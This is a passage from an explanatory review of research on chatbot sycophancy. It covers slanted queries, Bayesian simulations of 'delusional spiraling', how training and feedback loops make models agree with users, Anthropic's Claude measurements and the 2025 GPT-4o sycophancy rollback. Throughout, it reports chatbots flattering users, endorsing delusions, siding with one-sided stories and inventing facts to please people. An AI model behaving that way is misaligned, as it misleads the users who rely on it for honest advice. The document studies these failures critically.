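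The reasoning fails if the chatbot agrees with everyone. Many users seem to know that this can happen. Dan Jurafsky, a professor of linguistics and computer science quoted by Stanford University (2026), says that users are aware that models flatter them, and about a third of the companion users in the Elon survey had noticed too much agreement. But people who know that chatbots flatter users may still not recognize flattery in a reply that calls their own idea insightful. If they do recognize it and keep returning, that is better evidence of confirmation-seeking, though they may also be returning for help with practical tasks.

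The setting of the experiments is another reason for caution. Apart from Hall and Hart's, whose recruitment Lee doesn't describe, the main experiments above all used Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Most of the conversations lasted a few minutes, and participants usually had little to lose if the advice was bad. It is hard to say which way this biases the results, because with a marriage or a job at stake, some people would want a more honest adviser and others would be even more anxious to hear that they had done nothing wrong.

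The appeal of agreement seems to last longer than one conversation. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, each person discussed personal topics in 12 sessions with either an agreeing, a neutral or a challenging chatbot. Those with the agreeing chatbot consistently found it more helpful and felt better afterwards than the others did. They also felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, although the chatbot kept no memory of earlier sessions.

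In everyday life, however, people usually choose between chatbots that differ in price, speed and skill as well as in how much they agree with users, and many use whichever one they tried first. Someone who picks ChatGPT because it writes good cover letters also gets its agreeableness. Their continued use of it is poor evidence that they wanted a chatbot that agrees with them, even if they come to enjoy the agreement.

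## The view that people confirm their beliefs without meaning to

People can also get agreement without seeking it. Someone may ask a chatbot a question out of curiosity, word it in a way that hints at what they already think, get a reply that follows the hint, and become more confident in their belief. There is good evidence for the individual steps, much of it from research on search engines, but it is less clear how much they combine to produce this effect in everyday chatbot use.

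### How beliefs get into questions

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of narrow search, which means using queries that presume an answer. In the first, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, such as whether caffeine is good or bad for health and whether gas prices would rise. They then wrote the search term they would type into Google to learn more. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated which way each term leaned. On every topic, people's search terms tended to lean towards what they already believed, though the correlations were weak (r = 0.13 to 0.24).

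In the next study, 713 people chose a food or drink whose health effects they weren't sure about, and the link was stronger (r = 0.34). When Leung and Urminsky asked them why they had chosen their words, only 8% said they wanted to confirm what they believed, and leaving them out barely changed the correlation (r = 0.31). Tulane University quotes Leung as saying that people often pick terms that reflect their beliefs, "sometimes without even realizing it".

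Real searches show a similar pattern. In the weeks after the 2020 US presidential election, Google users in states with a higher Republican vote share searched more for "Trump won" or "Trump win", relative to the same phrases about Biden (r = 0.53). But this is weaker evidence that people search narrowly without meaning to confirm their beliefs, because many of these users had a favourite candidate and may have been hoping for good news.

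### What slanted questions do to beliefs

These correlations don't show whether wording changes beliefs. To test that, Leung and Urminsky ran six studies with 1,658 participants in total, randomly assigning each person one of two opposite search terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". People searched Google for the assigned term and then rated their opinion. In another study, 774 people read a reply to one of these terms from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5.

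| Topic | Terms that leaned one way | Link with prior belief (r) | Effect of assigned Google search (d) | Effect of assigned ChatGPT query (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine and health | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 | unclear |
| Gas prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Coronavirus and the economy | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 | not tested |
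| Bitcoin and society | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 | not tested |

On every topic, opinions differed in the direction of the assigned term. The paper gives the ChatGPT effect for caffeine as 0.1. This is probably a misprint, because an effect that small could not have been so clearly significant (p < 0.001) with about 200 people.

ChatGPT's replies mentioned the other side, but this didn't offset the slant of the question. The reply about the benefits of caffeine, for example, also warned of insomnia and a fast heartbeat.

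Leung and Urminsky tested whether people had just given the answer that their assigned search term seemed to call for. They showed 251 people the same results about caffeine, but told different groups that the results came from different searches. The groups' beliefs did not differ, so the differences in the main studies must have come from the search results.

Two more experiments used more realistic tasks. In one, 674 people chose a food or drink and typed their own query into what they thought was a new search engine. It secretly showed them results about either the health benefits or the health risks of their choice. Those who saw the benefits rated it healthier than those who saw the risks, at 4.30 compared with 3.62 on a seven-point scale. (The paper reports an effect size of 1.97, but its other figures imply about 0.35.) Both groups found the results about equally useful and relevant,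 and only 11% said they had worded their query to confirm a belief.

In the other study, 346 students in the Netherlands searched for the benefits or the risks of caffeine, then picked an energy drink to take home. Of those who had read about benefits, 52% took the caffeinated version, compared with 36% of those who had read about risks.

Most of these experiments exaggerate what happens when people choose their own words, because they compare two opposite slants, and 66% to 91% of the search terms in the first study didn't lean either way. The study that best shows the size of the whole effect had 751 people rate their beliefs about caffeine and write a search term. About half of them then searched with that term, and the others had to use "caffeine health benefits and risks".

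Among people who used their own search terms, those who started one point more favourable to caffeine ended up 0.64 points more favourable. Among those who used the balanced term, the difference was 0.55. The slant of people's own terms accounted for only 0.045 of the 0.64, or about 7%. Most of the rest is presumably people keeping their original opinion, as would be expected after one search about coffee.

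### Whether chatbots follow the wording

A slanted question can do harm only if the slant changes the answer, and with chatbots it often does. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, give the example of two people asking about intermittent fasting. One suggests that the science strongly supports it and hears that the evidence is encouraging, while the other suggests that it is mostly a fad and hears that they are right to be sceptical.

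*Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) found that models' answers followed a prompt's framing strongly when the prompt told them to support or challenge a claim, and much more weakly when it didn't. Questions that begin "don't you think" probably have an effect somewhere in between.

The effect isn't reliable, however. Stafford, in *Confirmation bias in search*, asked Google whether Sheffield was a safe city and whether it was an unsafe one, and got opposite answers. But when Stafford posted this online, others tried the same searches and found no difference. Some systems also correct for slanted queries. Leung and Urminsky noticed that Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing turned "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons" before searching. It didn't do this consistently, though, and slanted queries about caffeine still shifted people's beliefs.

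Stafford also doubts that opposite questions should always get the same answer, because the wording of a question carries information. Someone who asks about the risks of caffeine may be pregnant and have little use for a paragraph on how it improves alertness. A reply that sticks to the risks can be exactly what that person needs, even if it leaves them with a lopsided view of caffeine.

### Why looking for a "yes" is usually sensible

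Testing a hunch by looking for cases that fit it often works well, though it may sound like a mistake. Suppose a man gets a headache about one evening in 20 and suspects red wine. The obvious test is to drink some. If wine is the only cause and gives him a headache 80% of the time, a headache after wine is 16 times as likely if he is right as if he is wrong (0.80 ÷ 0.05). He could also test the hunch by skipping the wine, but an evening without a headache would be only about 1.05 times as likely if he is right (1 ÷ 0.95), because he rarely gets headaches anyway.

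Psychologists call this approach positive testing. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites Klayman and Ha's 1987 finding that positive testing is close to the best way to gather information when the thing one is trying to explain is rare. It fails when the hunch is narrower than the truth, as it was for Wason's students.

It also fails when the result depends on the hunch. Setting aside the power of suggestion, whether the man gets a headache has little to do with what he suspects. But if he tells a chatbot that he thinks red wine gives him headaches, and it lists reasons why wine might, he needs to know whether it would also have listed reasons for cheese if he had said he suspected cheese.

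The harm from overlooking this can build up quickly. Suppose the woman whose boyfriend cancelled their trip is 60% sure he was wrong, or odds of 1.5 to 1. She tells a chatbot what happened and it agrees with her. She assumes it is twice as likely to agree if he was wrong as if he wasn't, so she doubles her odds. She then asks twice more, adding a detail each time, and it keeps agreeing.

| Agreeing replies | Her odds that he was wrong | Her confidence |
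|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| 3 | 12 to 1 | 92% |

If the chatbot would have agreed whatever he had done, the likelihood ratio is 1 and she should still be 60% sure. She does the arithmetic correctly but misunderstands how the chatbot produces its replies.

Even if the chatbot had some judgment, 92% would probably be too high, because three replies from the same model to nearly the same story aren't independent. If the first reply was wrong about the boyfriend, the other two would likely be wrong as well.

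### When the chatbot supplies the examples

Batista and Griffiths turn this reasoning into a formal model. A user starts with some evidence, d₀, and forms beliefs about several hypotheses. She tells the chatbot one of them, h\*, chosen with probability proportional to how likely she thinks it is. The chatbot replies with a new piece of evidence, d₁. An unbiased chatbot draws this evidence from the way the world really is, and over many replies the user's beliefs move towards the truth. A sycophantic chatbot draws it from the way the world would be if h\* were true. The user doesn't know this, so she updates her beliefs as if the chatbot were unbiased.

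They prove that, averaged over users and replies, the sycophantic chatbot changes nothing:

average of P(h | d₀, d₁) = P(h | d₀)

The left side is the user's belief in a hypothesis after the reply, and the right side is her belief before it. But individual users' beliefs do change. Imagine 100 women who are each 60% sure that their boyfriend was wrong to cancel. At first, about 60 of them tell the chatbot that he was wrong and about 40 say that he had a good reason, and the chatbot gives each woman evidence for what she said. If the conversations go on long enough, about 60 women will be almost certain that he was wrong and about 40 will be almost certain that he wasn't. Their average belief is still 60%, and none of them has learned anything about her boyfriend.

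To see whether people behave like this, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a variant of Wason's game with GPT-5.1. The true rule was that all three numbers were even. Participants saw 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. The chatbot then gave them two more triplets, one at a time, and they guessed and rated again after each. Wason's students, by contrast, had proposed their own triplets.

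All the triplets fitted the true rule, but the researchers varied how the chatbot chose them:

| How the chatbot chose triplets | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the person's guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who played with the ordinary chatbot became more confident, although hardly any of them found the rule. Those who got random triplets found it five times as often, and most of the others in that group realized they didn't know it. Of the people who played with a fifth chatbot, which was instructed to praise their thinking enthusiastically, 11.8% found the rule. The examples that people didn't see therefore probably mattered more than flattery.

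This is good evidence for the view because, as in Wason's game, nobody had a stake in the answer. But the difference in discovery between triplets that fitted the guess and triplets that contradicted it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.143). The much larger gap between the ordinary chatbot and the random triplets is unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers hadn't committed to that comparison in advance.

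People who got random triplets were also the most likely to leave early. About 16% of them gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose triplets fitted their guess. If the most confused people left, the random group would look more successful than it was. But dropout can't explain a fivefold gap, because even if 16% of the group had left without guessing and all of them would have failed, the group's discovery rate would still be about 25%.

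The bigger problem is that the game took most people about five minutes and gave them only two new triplets. In real life, someone who suspects that a chatbot is just agreeing with them can ask it for a counterexample. The chatbot was also hosting a guessing game, and may have picked triplets to fit the guess because that seemed to be its task.

### Spirals in users who reason perfectly

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to extreme cases, in which people become dangerously confident of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with a chatbot. One of its examples is Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office tasks and doesn't seem to have been looking for confirmation of anything at first. Within weeks, he believed that he was trapped in a false universe.

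The researchers wanted to know whether this could happen to someone who reasons perfectly. They simulated an ideal Bayesian, a user who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She is trying to work out one yes-or-no fact, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. She states an opinion, choosing "yes" or "no" in proportion to her confidence in each.
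2. The chatbot privately sees two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. The chatbot either reports one of the two facts at random or, with a fixed probability, gives whichever reply will most increase her confidence in the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent something.
4. She updates her beliefs, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

Each reply multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4). If she receives twelve more misleading replies than truthful ones, her confidence in a falsehood rises from 50% to over 99%. Chandra and colleagues count it as a catastrophic spiral if her confidence passes 99% within 100 rounds. They ran 10,000 simulated conversations for each level of sycophancy.

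Such spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. They were significantly more common when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and the rate kept rising as the share of sycophantic replies grew. When every reply was sycophantic, half the users ended up almost certain of the falsehood, because they received no information about the truth and their final belief depended on which opinion they happened to state early on. A chatbot that invented facts at random also misled some users, but fewer than one that invented facts to please them.

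In this model, the user says what she thinks and the chatbot supports it, which makes her more likely to say the same thing in the next round. This happens without the chatbot trying to persuade her or the user trying to be right.

Chandra and colleagues then restricted the chatbot to true facts. This led to fewer spirals, but the chatbot could still mislead people by choosing which facts to mention. They also simulated a user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how often it was as she went along. She was much safer, and her risk was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot only when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, her risk declined because the flattery became easy to detect. She had more trouble detecting sycophancy when the chatbot selected true facts than when it invented them.

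These users are "ideal" only in how they update their beliefs, and their assumptions can still be wrong. The first user never considers that the chatbot might be flattering her, even after 100 rounds of agreement, which is a large mistake for an ideal reasoner. The second user is a fairer test of the claim that good reasoning isn't enough, and the effect on her is much smaller.

Neither simulated user can ask a friend, look anything up or take a break from the conversation. Chandra and colleagues chose the numbers in the model somewhat arbitrarily. They report that other choices change how common spirals are but not which conditions make them more common. The model shows that sycophancy can cause a spiral even when the user is unbiased, but because of these limitations it can't be used to estimate how many people are at risk.

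In the simulations, even a chatbot that flattered users in every reply led only half of the naive ones to the false belief. Some accounts claim more than this, such as United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, which describes the spiral as "structurally guaranteed" whatever the user believed at first.

Some evidence suggests that real conversations work in a similar way. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed chat logs of people with delusional beliefs, many of whom thought the chatbot was sentient. Chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the logs significantly better than one in which chatbots had no influence on users. But a better fit doesn't prove the chatbots caused the beliefs to grow, and logs from people with delusions can't show how often other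 users' beliefs change in the same way.

### How far ordinary users drift

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on 30 kinds of decision is the best evidence against a strong version of this view. People told the chatbot which way they were leaning, and most of its arguments supported them. Even so, the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions moved closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with choices people made without a chatbot. Their choices should have moved further apart if they had taken the chatbot's arguments at face value. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82% expected the choices to move further apart.

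Sycophancy still mattered. When the researchers told the chatbot to be more supportive, the two groups' choices barely moved closer together. But even then, they didn't move significantly further apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learn useful information from a slanted adviser and allow for the slant they expect. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people slightly more accurate. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than less frequent users, perhaps because they had learned how agreeable chatbots are. These frequent users may resemble Chandra and colleagues' second user, who discounts flattery because she expects it.

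This result seems to conflict with the rule-discovery experiment because the chatbots did different things. More than a third of the arguments from Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot went against the person's leaning. In the rule-discovery experiment, an example that happened to fit the person's guess gave no hint that the guess was wrong. A lopsided reply can still teach people something if it includes the other side. The woman may learn more from one sentence about why her boyfriend might have cancelled than from five about why she is upset.

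Conlon and Schwardmann caution that agreement might have a stronger effect on decisions that involve people's identity, and mention politics and conflicts between people as possible examples.

People may also dismiss contrary information after they receive it. If the woman accepts a reply that takes her side but looks for a second opinion when one doesn't, only the unwelcome replies risk being overturned, though she might think she is just being careful. Cheng and Reshidi show mathematically that such a habit could make chatbots more sycophantic. In their model, a company wants its chatbot to seem as reliable as advertised, and gains nothing directly from agreement. If users check every answer equally often, the company does best by exaggerating, giving answers further from what users expect than the evidence warrants. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than others,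 the company does best by moving some answers towards what users already believe. Cheng and Reshidi don't test whether people check answers in this way or whether companies respond to it.

### Whether the wish is really absent

The claim that people don't mean to confirm their beliefs is based partly on how few people, 8% and 11%, told Leung and Urminsky that they did. These figures are probably too low. Some people may have been under Kunda's illusion of objectivity, and others may not have wanted to admit their aim. The researchers had also asked everyone to search to learn about a topic, which may have made them more open-minded than they would have been at home.

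People's reactions to broader answers are better evidence. In their later experiments, Leung and Urminsky gave some people more balanced information than their queries called for, and these people found it just as useful and relevant. People who mainly wanted to hear that they were right should have been less satisfied. But the questions were about caffeine and whether thinking declines with age, and few people would mind being wrong about those. The woman has more at stake in whether her boyfriend treated her badly.

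*Hedonism as a motive for information search* suggests that enjoyment can influence where people get information more than they admit. In its experiments, people preferred sources biased towards good news, probably because the news was pleasant rather than because the sources seemed more credible. Their beliefs shifted as a result. Someone who keeps returning to the chatbot with the kindest replies might be doing the same, even if they describe it as research.

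But wanting to confirm a belief doesn't reliably lead people to confirm it. *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* describes an experiment on misinformation about Koreans in which researchers gave some people the goal of confirming what they were inclined to think. Searching online made people less likely to believe the misinformation whatever their goal, and belief fell most among those who were inclined to believe it and searched to confirm it.

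People can also end up believing a false story when they are trying to find out whether it is accurate. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* reports that people who searched online to check a news story became more likely to believe it, whether or not it was true. In the first of its studies, searching raised the chance that people would rate a story as true by 5.7 percentage points if it was false or misleading, and by 7.2 points if it was true.

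People's intentions may therefore be poor predictors of whether they end up confirming a belief. But the effect of their own wording is probably small in a single search. A correlation of 0.13 means that prior beliefs explain less than 2% of the variation in how people word a query, and even 0.34 means only about 12%. Beliefs may affect wording more with chatbots, because people write to them in whole sentences and often explain why they are asking. The woman would probably type "cancelled trip refund" into Google, but she might tell a chatbot that her boyfriend had let her down again.

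## The view that training and product design create the pattern

Developers have a lot of influence over whether a chatbot follows the slant of a question. On this view, people get agreement from chatbots mainly because of how companies build them, whatever the people came for. The usual explanation is a feedback loop:

1. People who compare replies for a company tend to prefer the ones that agree with the user.
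2. Training rewards the model for writing replies like those.
3. Users then meet agreement by default, without asking for it.
4. Satisfied users come back and press the thumbs-up button, which gives the company more data in favour of agreement.

If this view is right, a chatbot might tell the woman who asks whether her boyfriend was wrong to cancel their trip "yes" partly because of what raters preferred months earlier. Some evidence supports every step, but the link between the raters and the finished model is weaker than many accounts assume.

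### What raters prefer

The best-known early evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues, who in 2023 analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset in which paid workers had marked the more helpful reply in each pair. They used GPT-4 to label how the two replies differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether they matched the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply the workers chose. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthful replies were also more likely to be chosen.

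The team then tested Claude 2's preference model, a separate model that scores replies during training. When a user stated a misconception, it rated a persuasive reply that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Human raters also chose the truthful reply less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

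Those raters weren't the people who held the misconceptions, so they had no pride at stake. They may have picked the agreeing reply because it fooled them. That reply was unusually persuasive because the researchers had selected the best of 4,096 attempts.

More recent work suggests that raters' preference for agreement is modest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded replies from three collections of human choices. Often the two replies being compared were equally agreeable. When they differed, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the older collection that Sharma's team had used and in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' replies. In Community Alignment, which drew on people in five countries, the figure was about 52%.

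The preference for agreeable replies was often strongest when the user was right, which is when agreement is appropriate. When users made unsound claims about morals or relationships, the results differed between datasets. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 percentage points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A company could therefore get a more or less sycophantic model depending on whom it asks and what it asks them to judge.

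### From a weak preference to a strong habit

Even a modest preference could have a large effect in training. In a standard version of the mathematics, the preference model gives two replies scores that differ by *d*, the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. Ideal training then changes how often the chatbot writes each kind of reply:

new odds = old odds × e^(d/β)

Here β measures how strongly the developers hold the model to its earlier behaviour. If agreeing replies win 59% of the time, d is about 0.36. A model that used to agree half the time would then agree 67% of the time with a β of 0.5, and 97% with a β of 0.1. This assumes that the replies differ only in agreement, but in practice agreement competes with truthfulness and other qualities that raters like.

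Real training seems to be less simple. Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy increased while Claude 2 learned from its preference model, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed this up with three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Models first learn from huge amounts of raw text, then from example conversations, and only then from preferences. The researchers gave each copy three tests of sycophancy. On *ELEPHANT*, the test of how models give advice, most of the increase came before preference training:

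| Model | After raw text | After example conversations | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 41% | 77% | 74% |
| OLMo 3 | 53% | 84% | 88% |
| Tülu 3 | 48% | 75% | 74% |

Across the three tests and three models, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The versions trained only on raw text did worst on a test of whether models abandon correct answers when challenged.

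This is a serious objection to the loop, but it still leaves training as the cause. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may matter more than raters' preferences. Their result may not hold for larger models. Another model also wrote many of the example conversations, and if that model had already learned from human raters to agree with users, the raters' preferences could have influenced the training data indirectly.

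Training can also make chatbots too agreeable without human raters, because companies increasingly use AI models to judge replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write grading instructions for 20 desirable qualities. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views", and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. The team then trained copies of a small model on instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each quality. Copies trained to show a quality agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained to suppress one.

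The difference was small but in the same direction for all 20 qualities. However, the researchers had picked these qualities because they were likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen qualities had mixed effects. The experiment shows how a company could train a flattering assistant while trying to train a supportive one, but not how often this happens.

### What users meet by default

Many finished models do agree a lot, whatever the cause. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, describes a test in which 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did. In Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues' (2026) *The AI's Poker Face*, people in the UK talked aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for about ten minutes. The researchers told some versions of the model to hold a particular position, but nearly all the conversations were still sycophantic, meaning the model reinforced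 the user's opinion or softened its disagreement until it no longer really challenged them. The sycophancy wasn't associated with changes in people's opinions, but it did shape how they experienced the conversation, and a thumbs-up is likely to reflect that experience.

The best evidence on ordinary use is Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The company sampled 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. An automated classifier identified 37,657 of these, or about 6%, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of those conversations, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%.

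Another classifier checked for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. It flagged 9% of the guidance conversations as sycophantic, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationship conversations made up about a third of those flagged, more than any other topic.

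In some of these conversations, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. In others, it helped users see romantic interest in ordinary friendliness. The woman could easily get the first kind of reply, since the chatbot cannot ask her boyfriend why he cancelled.

Anthropic cites user pushback as one reason for the high rate of sycophancy in conversations about relationships. Users pushed back in 21% of these conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Part of that difference may come from how sycophancy was measured, because a chatbot can only back down if someone challenges it.

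More frequent pushback also can't explain much of the gap between topics. If pushback were all that mattered, we would expect a sycophancy rate of about 11% for relationships:

0.21 × 18% + 0.79 × 9% ≈ 11%

The actual rate was 25%, so something else about these conversations must matter more. One-sided stories are a plausible explanation, and Anthropic also mentions them.

These results make Claude look much less sycophantic than laboratory tests of other models might suggest, since the classifier passed 91% of the guidance conversations. But the classifier was also a Claude model, and staff checked only a small subset of its decisions by hand. If both models applied the same standard for reasonable support, the classifier would have missed some sycophancy. The records also can't show whether users who pushed back wanted agreement or were correcting a misunderstanding.

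### Training a model to agree less

Anthropic used these findings to train two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It identified the kinds of pushback that tended to make Claude give in, such as criticising its first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and invented relationship scenarios that included them. The model in training wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour.

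To test the result, Anthropic took real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, in which earlier models had been sycophantic. The new models continued these conversations as if they had written the earlier replies themselves. This is a hard test because models tend to stay consistent with what they have written. Opus 4.7's sycophancy rate on relationship guidance was half that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Its rate also fell in other areas, although the new scenarios were all about relationships.

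The training may have caused the improvement, but Anthropic doesn't claim that it did. Many things change between one model and the next, and the company had no version of Opus 4.7 trained without the new scenarios for comparison. The test could also have exaggerated the fall if it included conversations that Opus 4.6 had handled badly, since that would have made it unusually hard for that model. And a rate from deliberately difficult conversations doesn't measure how often the woman would get a sycophantic reply on an ordinary evening.

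### The GPT-4o update

The clearest example of users' approval feeding back into a model is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined changes to memory, training data and the use of feedback, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

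The problem got through the company's checks before launch. The updated model did well on standard tests, none of which specifically measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and launched the update because users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call".

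OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, 2025. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI said in its first public explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025).

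This is good evidence that a company can make a chatbot more sycophantic by pursuing users' approval, and that users may like the result at first. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up button in particular was responsible, because OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and hasn't published a test that separates the new reward from the other changes.

User feedback was also among the signals OpenAI was monitoring when it discovered the problem. People can like a single reply that praises them but dislike a chatbot that does it constantly. The woman might be pleased on Friday to read that she deserves better, but find the chatbot grating by Sunday, after it has praised everything else she typed.

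### The people who wanted GPT-4o back

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Many protested online with the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the old model back as an option. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite more protests. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users objected partly because its replacement seemed cold.

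The protesters gave many reasons other than missing the flattery, and OpenAI had withdrawn the April update behind it months before the first protest. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed an emotional bond with the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Many users also resented losing the choice of model, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to".

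The larger of the two studies is by Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, who collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. An AI model sorted them, and about 23,000 gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o. Each post could count towards two reasons:

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship | 37% |
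| Its style and the quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help and a shared history of work | 11% |

None of these reasons is a wish for agreement, but someone who misses a chatbot that always took their side might well call that trust or a pleasant style. The protests are better evidence that some people want comfort and continuity from a particular model than that they want agreement.

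They can't show how many people do. Wu's posts came from 6,270 accounts and Lai's from 381, and people who were content with GPT-5 had no reason to join in. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 0.1% of that would still be 500,000 people. Some people who preferred GPT-4o may also have stayed with the new default out of convenience.

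The protesters' attachment may also result from design. By Wu's count, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, so many people presumably got used to it without choosing it. The later protests show that people had come to value it, but not that they first came to ChatGPT looking for such a companion or that OpenAI was meeting an existing demand.

### Memory and personal profiles

Remembering a user can make a chatbot more likely to agree with them. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain and Park (2025) tested models with two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. The models tended to agree more when they had this background, and summaries of what the model remembered about a user had the largest effect, with a 45% increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) also found that memory software can increase sycophancy from one conversation to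 the next.

Part of the effect seems to come from giving the model a profile that fits the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph description of an invented user before a message written for that user. This raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models they tested, by an average of seven percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of a different person made little difference, and a long conversation about maths, science and coding slightly reduced agreement.

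The model's role may matter too. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models with random profiles covering traits such as age, education and personality. Another model then compared each reply with one written without a profile. The table shows how often the personalised reply scored higher, with 50% meaning no difference.

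| Task | Validated feelings more | Accepted the user's view more |
|---|---|---|
| Giving personal advice | 66% | 27% |
| Judging the user's conduct | 64% | 51% |
| Debating an opinion | not reported | 70% |

When giving advice, personalised models were kinder but more likely to question how the user saw the problem. If a chatbot knew that the woman was prone to anxiety, it might sympathise more and ask whether one cancelled trip really meant that her boyfriend didn't care. In a debate, the same kind of information made models more open to the user's opinion. Only one model was tested in longer debates, and having a profile didn't make it change sides more often unless the simulated user also drew on personal experience in every reply.

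These results partly conflict with the finding that a profile increases inappropriate agreement. The profiles may explain some of the conflict. Kelley and Riedl assigned theirs at random, and a random profile contains little evidence that the user's worry is justified. They also removed most of the background from the requests for advice. Real memories, by contrast, are often about the problem the user is asking about.

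The evidence so far is about chatbots' replies, mostly to invented users. *AI-Induced Confirmation Bias* (Thaler and Wang, 2026) describes a registered trial that would also measure how a chatbot's memory affects people's beliefs. In it, 1,000 participants will discuss Donald Trump's trade and economic policies with an AI interviewer, then estimate the chance that public approval of each will rise over the next month. Some will make their estimates with help from a chatbot that has read their interview, some with help from one that hasn't, and some without help.

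The researchers expect memory to pull the chatbot's forecasts towards what people already thought, and those forecasts to pull people's own estimates the same way. They will also ask participants how much they would pay for the memory feature, which should help show whether people value it. They haven't reported any results from the trial yet.

### Political answers and chosen personalities

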